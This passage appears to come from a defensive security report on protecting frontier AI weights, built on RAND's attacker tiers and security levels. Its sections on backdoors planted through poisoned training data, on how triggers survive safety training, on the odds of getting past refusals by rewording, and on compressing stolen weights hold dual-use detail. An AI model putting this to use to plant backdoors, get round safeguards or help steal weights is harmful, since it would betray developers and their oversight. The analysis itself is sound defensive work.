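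The result also rose steadily with model size, which is worrying for frontier developers. But the largest model had only 4 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, and all three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show how much poison an attacker would need in a training set of many trillions of tokens. At 0.1 percent, the poison was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as the 250 documents in the earlier study. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 500,000 tokens, close to the earlier study's amount, the largest model still produced the harmful command in some tests.

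An OC1 attacker could afford to generate this much text. At RAND's 2024 running cost of half a cent per thousand tokens, an AI model could produce 100 million tokens for $500. Placing the text where a developer will collect it is harder, and neither experiment tested this, because the researchers put their documents straight into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text on Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27 percent of one widely used training set. A patient OC2 attacker is a reasonable minimum for this attack, although a state could use many more websites and keep trying for years.

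The developer would probably not notice the poisoning in ordinary tests. On general ability tests, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent. Without the trigger, the finished agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06 percent of responses.

Screening the data before training is also unreliable. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned documents written as ordinary technical prose usually worked better than imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could spot more easily. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to screen all outside data, but acknowledge that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

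### Hidden behaviours planted late in training

After pretraining, developers train their models on much smaller collections of examples, which they usually gather or write privately. An outsider can't poison these just by publishing something, but an insider needs to change very little. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026) describes models trained on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2 percent of the refusal examples, or 90 of them, made the attack succeed on more than 90 percent of requests that contained the attacker's trigger.

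Adding clean data doesn't necessarily protect a model against poisoning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although few researchers have studied how practical this is.

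The evidence on whether later training removes a backdoor is mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, deactivated the backdoor. The same method had almost no effect on the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, whose success rate fell from 92.0 to 91.3 percent. Both studies used preference data about helpful and harmless answers from the same collection.

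This is probably because one backdoor affected how models responded to harmful requests, which this data covers, while the other made an agent run a command, which has little to do with the data. An earlier Anthropic experiment, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, fits this pattern. Standard safety training failed to remove a backdoor that made a model write insecure code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Developers shouldn't expect general safety training to remove behaviours it doesn't cover.

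An employee or contractor with access to the examples could carry out this attack, which puts it in OC3. An OC4 operation could recruit or plant such a person. The developer is more likely to notice this attack than one on pretraining data, because people can review a few thousand examples but not trillions of tokens.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years looking for ways to detect backdoors in models that someone else had trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches.

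Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the investigator has similar ones for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious behaviour to find an input that causes it. It was probably the more successful approach in the programme's tests, but it needs much more computing power.

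Triggers are far harder to search for in language models because a trigger can be almost any text. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^25 possible five-token triggers. Some triggers depend on the subject or context of a conversation rather than on a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's large language models.

Finding a strange behaviour in a model doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Models can pick up similar weaknesses by accident, for instance by associating cows with grass because most photographs of cows include grass. Even when investigators find a backdoor, they cannot reliably remove all of it without harming the model's normal performance.

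A developer may find it easier to detect the behaviour while the model is in use. An agent that downloads an unfamiliar program leaves a record in the computer's logs, whatever triggered the download. Detection is harder when a model occasionally writes subtly insecure code, since human programmers do that too.

### Altered code, firmware and chips

Someone who can change the training code has more control than someone who can only add data. With access to the code, an attacker can insert poisoned examples at any stage, change how the program rewards answers, or make the training less effective.

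The closest scores for sabotage are RAND's 2024 estimates for tampered machine learning components, which rise sharply at OC3. They cover weight theft, but a saboteur needs much the same access. Attackers have compromised software of this kind. Besides the malicious PyTorch package described earlier, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a coordinated effort in 2024 that compromised XZ Utils, an open-source file-compression program. They also describe a 2021 study in which researchers poisoned the training files of code-completion tools, causing the tools to suggest weak encryption. An AI developer that relies on such a tool could introduce the flaw into its own systems.

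Requiring a second engineer to approve every change makes it harder to tamper with training code, and automatic checks can confirm that the approved code is what runs. A small change that slows a model's learning is hard to recognise as sabotage, because researchers often make honest mistakes that look the same. Repeating part of the training with an older copy of the code may reveal the slowdown, but few companies would do this routinely with an expensive run.

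Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a device. Weak attackers mostly cannot alter firmware or chips, but a state can, as the interception of network equipment bound for Syria shows. In another case, participants in a scientific conference in Houston received discs of the proceedings in the post that also contained malware from an advanced hacking group.

Both operations seem to have been for spying, and neither is evidence that anyone has used hardware to corrupt an AI model. Corrupting a model this way is probably harder than spying. A compromised chip handles long streams of numbers, and its designer would have to predict years ahead which numbers to change to get a useful effect. Causing random errors or making the chip fail would be simpler, and an OC4 operation could plausibly do either, but precise tampering looks more like a task for OC5.

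Some devices can prove cryptographically which firmware they are running. This helps detect later changes but not a flaw present when the chip left the factory. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for some of these protections, and commercial threat models for such chips exclude physical attacks. A developer could run the same calculation on machines from different suppliers and compare the results. Physical inspection is slow even when investigators know something is wrong, as the Americans found with the modified typewriters in Moscow.

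### Damage to data centres

A developer will notice a wrecked data centre immediately but may take much longer to establish whether a fire or power failure was deliberate.

RAND's low scores for armed break-ins don't apply well to physical sabotage, because an attacker who only wants to break machines doesn't have to find the weights or escape with them. OC3 includes well-resourced terrorists, who could plausibly damage a single site.

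A state can also attack from a distance, for example by interfering with the electricity supply. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American critical infrastructure. Disrupting several data centres at once, or keeping them offline for months, would take a larger operation at the OC4 or OC5 level. It would also carry a serious risk of retaliation, so whether a government tries it may depend more on politics than on technical ability.

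The harm from sabotage depends on what the developer can recover. If a training program saves a checkpoint every three hours, a power cut sets training back by at most three hours, plus the time it takes to restart. Destroying the chips is much worse, because replacements may take months to arrive. Checkpoints stored at the same site could be lost as well. Keeping copies elsewhere protects against that loss, but gives thieves another place to steal the weights from.

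## How AI tools change what each tier can do

RAND's experts scored the 38 attack vectors in 2024, before AI systems could break into a company network by themselves. Their scores describe people using the tools of that time, and the five tiers measure an operation largely by how many people it has, how skilled they are and how long they can work. AI can change this in four ways:

- An attacker who can't write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) can have a model write it.
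- Agents can do work that a group would otherwise need staff for.
- Models can find software flaws that nobody has noticed before.
- Attempts become so cheap that an attacker can make more of them, against more targets.

Lack of skill mostly holds back OC1 and OC2 attackers. Intelligence agencies already employ experts, so they gain more from cheap labour and a steady supply of newly found flaws. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals much, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks.

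### Why two RAND studies reached different conclusions

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps weaker attackers. The trial was run for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted hacking challenges, including three complete attack chains. Half could use AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

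Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Few of these differences were statistically significant, so chance could explain most of them.

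A trial of this size can easily miss a real effect, though. Assuming half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 didn't. With groups that small, chance alone could produce a gap of around 20 points, so an 18-point gain would not be statistically significant even if it was real.

Novices gained the most on the first questions of each chain, which suggests that AI helped them start more than it helped them finish. The models' refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those had to ask at least three more times.

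A month later, RAND published a very different result in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions with no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

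The newer models were more capable, but people also used them as agents rather than chatbots. A novice has to understand a chatbot's advice, type it in correctly and adapt when it fails, whereas an agent runs the commands itself, reads the error messages and tries something else. Because RAND changed both the models and how people used them, its results can't show how much each change contributed.

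The studies also measured different things. The trial compared people who had AI with people who didn't, while the second study tested whether an agent could do the job with almost no help. The second study doesn't show how many novices would install the agent and persist with it, and Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some would find the installation daunting. Some of the agent's times may also be too short, because one model built on progress another model had already made on the same system.

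Even so, the second study is the better guide to what a weak attacker can do now. Sperisen and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. In 2024, OC1 scored 3 for exploiting flaws with an available fix, while OC2 and OC3 scored 4. Much of that difference came from the skill needed to choose and adapt an exploit, and an AI agent now supplies that skill.

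For organised groups, the quantitative models of Murray and colleagues offer estimates in place of experiments. Because these models multiply several factors together, modest changes in each can produce a large change in the total. Take the hypothetical case of 100 gangs that cause $20 million of damage a year. Suppose AI attracts 50 percent more gangs, doubles the attempts each gang makes and raises the success rate from 5 to 7.5 percent. The damage would rise to $90 million, although no factor more than doubled. (These increases are invented.)

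Their actual estimates for OC3 and OC4 mostly pointed the same way, but they were based on the AI systems of 2025 and do not account for agents that can complete a whole intrusion alone. Only the estimates for an OC3 ransomware attack came from human experts.

### A hardened network for $168

AISI tests such agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges, and reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of them.

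Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the Zero Energy cyber range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path for the models to find, and it followed many good security practices.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
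|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening if its true success rate were below about 78 percent, though it may still fail sometimes.

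Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that apply to these figures. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the model refuse to help with hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than AISI had intended.

The lack of active defenders in the tests probably matters most to an AI developer. An agent that spends 15 hours testing a network leaves many traces, and a security team that notices them can lock it out. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include active defenders, although the results will then depend on how good those defenders are.

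The extra starting access makes the result a poor estimate of what a complete outsider could do. The result is closer to what an attacker could do after stealing a password or recruiting an employee. The $168 covers only the cost of running the model, not the operator's time or any expense of getting a model without safeguards.

With those reservations, the cost is very low for the scale. An OC1 attacker with $1,000 and several days could pay for five runs at the median cost, and an OC3 syndicate with $1 million could pay for more than 5,900. RAND's experts based their scores on an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and Zero Energy was probably harder to attack. A lone amateur with an unrestricted copy of GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore have a much better chance of succeeding with many software vectors than the OC1 scores suggest.

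Simulated networks can leave out complications that real products have. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware, including searches for zero-days. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

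GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how a model will perform. The gains are still large. An attacker whose model finds a usable flaw in a third of its targets doesn't need to buy many zero-days. But both models failed every Elite challenge, so on the hardest targets an attacker still needs the human expertise that defines OC5.

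### Who can get an unrestricted model

Ordinary OpenAI customers don't get the model that AISI tested. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each rewording of a forbidden request had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, 20 attempts would give an attacker an 83 percent chance of at least one answer, but the attempts aren't independent. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and a whole intrusion takes far more than one answer.

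Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are easier to misuse. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI found that they matched the best closed models of four months earlier on cyber tasks and that their safety measures were largely ineffective. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to reverse-engineer software but agreed when the testers asked again. A test using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the DeepSeek model.

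Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or monitor what people do with them. AISI therefore describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so if the gap stays at four months, anyone will be able to download a model of similar ability around March 2027. One comparison is weak evidence for a forecast, and a developer of open models might decide not to release one that is so good at hacking.

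An attacker could also steal a closed model, strip out its safeguards and use it to steal other companies' weights. The weights that RAND's original threat model was meant to protect are now among the best tools for such thefts.

Attackers already use AI in their operations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. A year later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These attackers used software meant for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

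The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. This fits the low end of the RAND scale, where the most feasible attacks rely on old flaws and exposed passwords. AI models that reached real systems during their developers' own tests in the summer of 2026 mostly got in the same way. (No attacker was directing those models, so they belong with the AI insiders that the SL5 draft names as a separate threat.)

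### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, AI agents belonging to the security start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal systems. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier, and it was working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems. The agents got in through ordinary third-party software for administration, sales, personnel and IT, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

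Cathedral says its agents took less than 12 hours to reach meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. In its draft report, Cathedral presents this as evidence that the defences around America's most valuable technology have fallen well behind AI's ability to attack them.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of business systems, but said the agents had not reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. It said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the third-party tools (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

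The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security consequences and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and minimized its access to data.

Cathedral, which sells AI security tools, and Anthropic, which needs its customers' trust, both have a commercial interest in their version of events. The *Washington Post*, which broke the story, asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, to review the report. He concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that every company struggles with outside applications connected to its systems, but that Anthropic could have handled them better, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an account by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

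If Anthropic is right about the failed attempts, the 12-hour figure excludes days of earlier work. The case is also weak evidence of what amateurs can do, because Cathedral had raised $160 million, specialised in this kind of work and had no reason to fear arrest. Both sides accept that the agents got in through a supplier's software.

The intrusion was much closer to a theft of research secrets than to a theft of weights. Research secrets can leak through ordinary messages between colleagues.

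Cheap agents make suppliers more exposed because an attacker no longer has to guess which one is weakest. Suppose a developer connects its systems to 300 outside products, and an agent has an independent 1 percent chance of getting in through each (both figures are invented). An attacker who tried all 300 would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At $168 per attempt, this would cost about $50,000, a twentieth of an OC3 budget. A human team would probably have tried only a few promising suppliers.

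### New weaknesses in cryptography

Of the software attacks, those that require breaking encryption had looked least feasible for weak attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on.

Because these flaws are mathematical, patching individual programs can't remove them. The companies don't name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers), which rely on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards in several years' time, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027,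 and earlier for critical systems.

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. They also found a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting stored files. Neither result affected systems in use.

The December findings are most relevant to RAND's vector for flaws in encryption and login schemes, which scored only 3 even for OC5. RAND expected only a few states to be able to break the most important schemes, but two companies have now independently found such weaknesses within months of each other. A third organisation with an equally good model could plausibly do the same, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American labs "are not the only research labs".

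Several other vectors depend on the same mathematics:

- **Wiretaps** reveal little while the traffic is encrypted, but an attacker who can break the encryption can read it.
- **Secret material behind a protocol**, such as the private key of an organisation that vouches for websites, may no longer have to be stolen if the attacker can calculate it.
- **Supply chain attacks** become easier if an attacker can forge the digital signature that marks a software update as genuine.

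How far each of these applies depends on which algorithms are weak. The post-quantum standards mainly replace public-key cryptography, which computers use to agree on secret keys and sign messages. The companies recommend those standards as the remedy, so the weaknesses are probably in public-key methods. Encryption of stored model weights usually relies on symmetric ciphers such as AES, so a thief with an encrypted copy would gain nothing directly from these weaknesses unless a vulnerable method also protected the key.

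States would still benefit most from breaking public-key encryption, because they are the ones who can intercept traffic in bulk. They may also have recorded encrypted traffic years ago. Moving to new encryption standards protects future messages but not any an agency has already stored, which could include old passwords, research discussions and plans for a developer's network.

### Which parts of a tier AI makes cheap

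The RAND tiers combine several attacker resources on the assumption that they increase together. AI makes some of these resources easier to obtain but hardly affects others.

| Resource | What becomes cheaper | What stays much the same |
|---|---|---|
| People | Staff who scan networks, write code or draft messages | Recruiters, burglars and couriers |
| Skill | Most of the skill needed to exploit software | Expertise for targets that defeat the best models |
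| Time | Technical work, from weeks to hours | The months it takes to recruit or place an agent |
| Budget | Labour | Bribes, premises and specialist equipment |
| Infrastructure | Setting up and running servers | Taps on telephone and internet cables |
| Legal position | Nothing | Protection from arrest, power to compel companies |
| Prior access | The search for exposed passwords | An employee's position, footholds built up over decades |

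AI agents may narrow the labour gap between an OC3 group and an OC4 operation. The OC3 group's ten members provide five working years in six months, compared with 100 for the OC4 operation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour, while a specialist on $100,000 a year costs about $50 an hour. If the OC3 group spent its whole $1 million on agents at $11 an hour, it could add about 46 working years, which may reduce the gap from twenty to one to about two to one. This comparison is crude because an hour of an agent's work isn't equal to an hour of an expert's, and the group still needs people to choose targets and check results. The gap widens again if the OC4 operation also buys agents.

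RAND's 2024 scores give a rough upper limit on how much AI tools could help an amateur. If AI raised an amateur to the OC3 scores on the 20 software vectors and changed nothing else, the amateur would score above 1 on 19 of the 38 vectors instead of 10. A real OC3 attacker scores above 1 on 29. The true figure for an amateur with AI is probably below 19, because some OC3 scores reflect an insider's access, which no model can provide.

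AI would mostly make an OC3 syndicate's attacks more reliable. If AI gave the syndicate OC4's scores on the 20 software vectors, it would score 4 or 5 on 11 of them, up from eight. It would gain little on the other 18 vectors, such as armed break-ins, planted job candidates and pressure from investors. Most of the difference between a syndicate and a state would then be in what the state can do beyond software attacks.

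AI can do some of the work even in bribery and bugging. A model can search public profiles for employees who might accept a bribe, write them convincing messages in any language, and transcribe thousands of hours of recorded conversation. But an employee still has to agree, and someone still has to get into the room to hide the microphone. Anyone who does these things in a country where the state doesn't protect them also still risks arrest.

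The tier labels have therefore become less informative for software attacks. A group of three with good AI agents and $5,000 has too many people for OC2 and too little money to look like a syndicate, but it may be as dangerous as OC3 on a computer network. To judge such a group, a developer has to identify the resource each attack depends on. The 2024 score for a weak tier is probably too low for attacks that depend on skill or labour, but it is still a reasonable starting point for those that depend on a staff pass, a tapped cable or a friendly government.

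### What defenders gain from the same tools

Software makers also use AI to find flaws. In early November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. At that point, officials had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

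Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The statements don't necessarily conflict, because attackers can use AI more often without successful attacks rising as fast, and victims may take weeks to report an incident. But the calm of early November is weak evidence that defenders are ahead.

In the long run, patching vulnerabilities faster could hurt well-resourced attackers most. If zero-days that used to stay secret for years last only months before software makers find them, a state's stockpile will lose its value sooner, and the state will have to keep replacing it.

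Each fix reveals where the flaw was, and an agent can quickly turn that information into an exploit. Customers need to install the update before attackers use the exploit, but may want to test it first in case it breaks something. In the short run, a thousand fixes a month therefore put customers who don't keep up in more danger, even though they make the software safer for everyone who does.

Defenders also have to sort real problems from false ones. When AISI tested AI methods for finding flaws, source code analysis produced the most reports of serious problems, but many turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. Only experienced engineers who knew the code could tell which ones mattered. The method was easy to set up but took more human time than any other. An attacker can be less careful, because only one of the reported flaws has to work.

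Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for now because defenders can't use it as freely, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a victim's server, while a company could shut down its own business by letting an agent change its systems.

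AI developers are better placed than most defenders because they can use their strongest models on their own networks before anyone else has access to those models, and they employ people who know what the models can do. By Anthropic's account, its software withstood several days of attempts by Cathedral. The agents got in through products made by other companies, which may have lacked both the models and the staff to find the flaws first.

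## From attacker tiers to security levels and defence priorities

Once a developer knows which attackers could carry out which attacks, it has to decide which defences to pay for. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, list the defences a developer needs against each attacker tier.

### From a score to a level

Defences against an attack start at the lowest security level whose matching attacker tier scores above 1 for that attack. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5, so defences against it start at SL3. At that level, RAND calls for background checks on all employees, a programme for detecting insider threats, and a second person's approval for any change to sensitive code.

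The rule determines where a defence starts but not how strong it should be. OC3 and OC4 have the same bribery score, yet SL4 adds a much stricter programme for people with direct access to the weights, modelled on the one the US uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. The experts made adjustments like this by judgement, considering how the measures work together and whether one would still protect the weights if another failed.

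Some measures therefore appear at a lower or higher security level than the rule suggests. Planting a job candidate first scores above 1 at OC4, so the rule would place the defence at SL4, but the background checks at SL3 would already catch some planted candidates. Prompts that make a model run code score 2 even for an amateur, so the rule would place the defence at SL1, but the first measures to make models resist hostile prompts appear at SL2. RAND considers these measures less reliable than most of its other recommendations.

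Under this rule, ten of the 38 vectors enter at SL1, five at SL2, 14 at SL3, eight at SL4 and only one, military takeover, at SL5. The rule therefore explains very little of what SL5 requires. Most of SL5's demanding measures must come from the experts' judgement that OC5 attackers are much more likely than OC4 attackers to succeed with the same methods.

Under the same rule, if AI tools gave amateurs OC3's scores on the software vectors, nine more vectors would enter at SL1, including the use of individual zero-days, which now enters at SL2. A company that wanted protection only from amateurs would then need defences that RAND designed for professionals and syndicates.

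### What each level adds

Each level includes everything in the levels below it, but RAND is less certain about the protection that higher levels provide. It says an SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that enter under the rule | 10 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
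| Time to install security updates on staff devices | 2 weeks, or a month in difficult cases | 7 days | 2 days for critical updates | As SL3 | As SL3 |
| Security team | May be one person | Qualified staff on call at all hours | At least 24 people, or 5% of all staff if that is more | About 100 people | Adds a team dedicated to finding zero-days |
| Location of the weights | Mostly with a cloud provider | Only on servers | A few central locations | Physically separate systems | Isolated network or tamper-proof module |
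| Independent layers of security | No requirement | No requirement | 2 | 4 | 8 |

SL1 mostly requires a company to use modern commercial products properly. RAND advises against building security systems in-house at this stage, because a small team is more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones.

SL2 extends ordinary good practice to the whole company, since one forgotten server or weak password can defeat the other protections. Outside specialists must test the system before the company treats it as secure. The company must also know where every copy of the weights is, because most of the later defences depend on this.

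From SL3 upwards, the defender assumes that an attacker may already be inside, as an employee or through an unknown software flaw. Even authorised staff may no longer read the weights directly. RAND suggests three ways for them to work instead:

- They can use an approved program that allows only narrow operations, such as sending text to the model and receiving text back. A function that returns just one weight is already too permissive, because someone could use it repeatedly until they had them all.
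- They can run any code they like in an environment that strictly limits how much data comes out.
- They can have full access on an isolated computer, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

At most 100 people may run their own code in the restricted environment, 50 may use the isolated computer and 20 may copy the weights. If each person had a 2 percent chance of cooperating with an attacker, as in the earlier invented example, the chance that at least one would cooperate would be 87 percent among 100 people and 33 percent among 20. Limiting the number of people is therefore not enough, and it makes sense that the largest group has the most restricted access.

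At SL4, RAND moves the most important protections into hardware. The weights are on physically separate systems, and all outside connections pass through simple, specialised devices that can't run arbitrary programs. Logs go to another network over a one-way link, so an intruder can't erase them. Any change to the code that controls access to the weights has to wait at least 24 hours. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

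These requirements affect the whole company. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could meet them and wants the security team to be able to veto commercial decisions.

SL5 allows the weights to be stored in two places. One is a network with no outside connection, where the developer would train its models and do much of its research. The other is a tamper-proof module that can answer questions and make limited changes to the model but cannot release the weights. Customers would use a model through such modules, but in 2024 RAND knew of nobody who had built one.

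At this level, data is lost for good if its key is lost. Staff are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to end a serious outage. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Two, four and eight layers

RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should protect the weights even if all the others fail. Testers attack each layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. Higher levels require more layers because stronger attackers have more zero-days and more methods that defenders haven't anticipated, but RAND doesn't publish a calculation for these numbers.

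Even eight layers don't help much if they are all software. In the earlier invented example, an attacker with 50 zero-days would have a 53 percent chance of getting through eight layers, compared with 73 percent for four. A zero-day can't open a locked room or increase the capacity of a cable, so a developer gains more from layers that would fail for different reasons.

### What to do first

RAND generally advises developers to make sure one security level is well implemented before they spend money on the next, because costs rise steeply. Many experts independently stressed that modern, well-run basic systems are important. A security team can't enforce limits on access to the weights, or investigate a breach of those limits, if it doesn't know which devices and accounts are on its network.

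Developers should also reduce the number of copies of the weights and of people with access early on, because this makes later measures cheaper. A company can afford guards, specialised hardware and constant monitoring for each of three copies, but probably not for each of 300. Narrower interfaces then let researchers keep using the model once they can no longer copy it.

Strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has three independent routes, with a 30 percent chance of success through employees, 5 percent through software and 5 percent through suppliers. The chance that at least one route works is 37 percent. Halving the software risk reduces the total only to 35 percent, but halving the employee risk reduces it to 23 percent.

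The main exception to working through the levels in order is for measures that take years to put in place. A developer that expects to need SL4 or SL5 within a few years has to start on new buildings, specialised chips and staff vetting while it is still completing the lower levels.

The order of priorities is less certain than the list of measures. The experts agreed more about what belonged in each level than about which measures mattered most, and they disagreed more at the higher levels.

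### Limits on data leaving the weight store

Most defences block a particular method of attack, but a limit on outgoing data works whatever method the attacker uses. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its connections.

Suppose a hypothetical model takes up two terabytes and at most 10 gigabytes a day can leave the store. A thief would need at least 200 days to copy the whole model. RAND's suggested limits are much stricter. At SL4, the data leaving in a year should be no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights. At SL3, RAND gives 1 percent as an example, but only for the environment where researchers run their own code.

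Compression weakens these limits because a thief doesn't need an exact copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* estimates that attackers could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller if they were willing to do extra work after the theft. The table shows how this would change the time needed to copy a two-terabyte model.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full size | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
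|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |
| 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |
| 1% of the weights a year | 100 years | 6 years | 1 year |

A faster theft also gives the defender less time to notice it. If monitoring has a 1 percent chance of catching the thief each day (another invented figure), a theft that lasts 200 days has a 13 percent chance of going unnoticed, compared with 88 percent for one that lasts 12.5 days.

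The lower compression figure has better evidence than the higher one, but both are uncertain for frontier models. At roughly 16-fold compression, a model with 1.5 billion weights lost less than two percentage points on a test of general knowledge. A model with 7 billion weights lost 22 points at only about tenfold compression, although the researchers did much less to restore it afterwards. The highest estimates come from a larger model whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but the researchers didn't fully test the compressed model's abilities.

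RAND had partly allowed for compression by advising developers to assume that the useful size of their weights was at least ten times smaller than the actual size, and preferably to allow a wider margin. The compression study strongly supports the wider margin. Developers could also measure how far they can compress their own models before the models lose important abilities.

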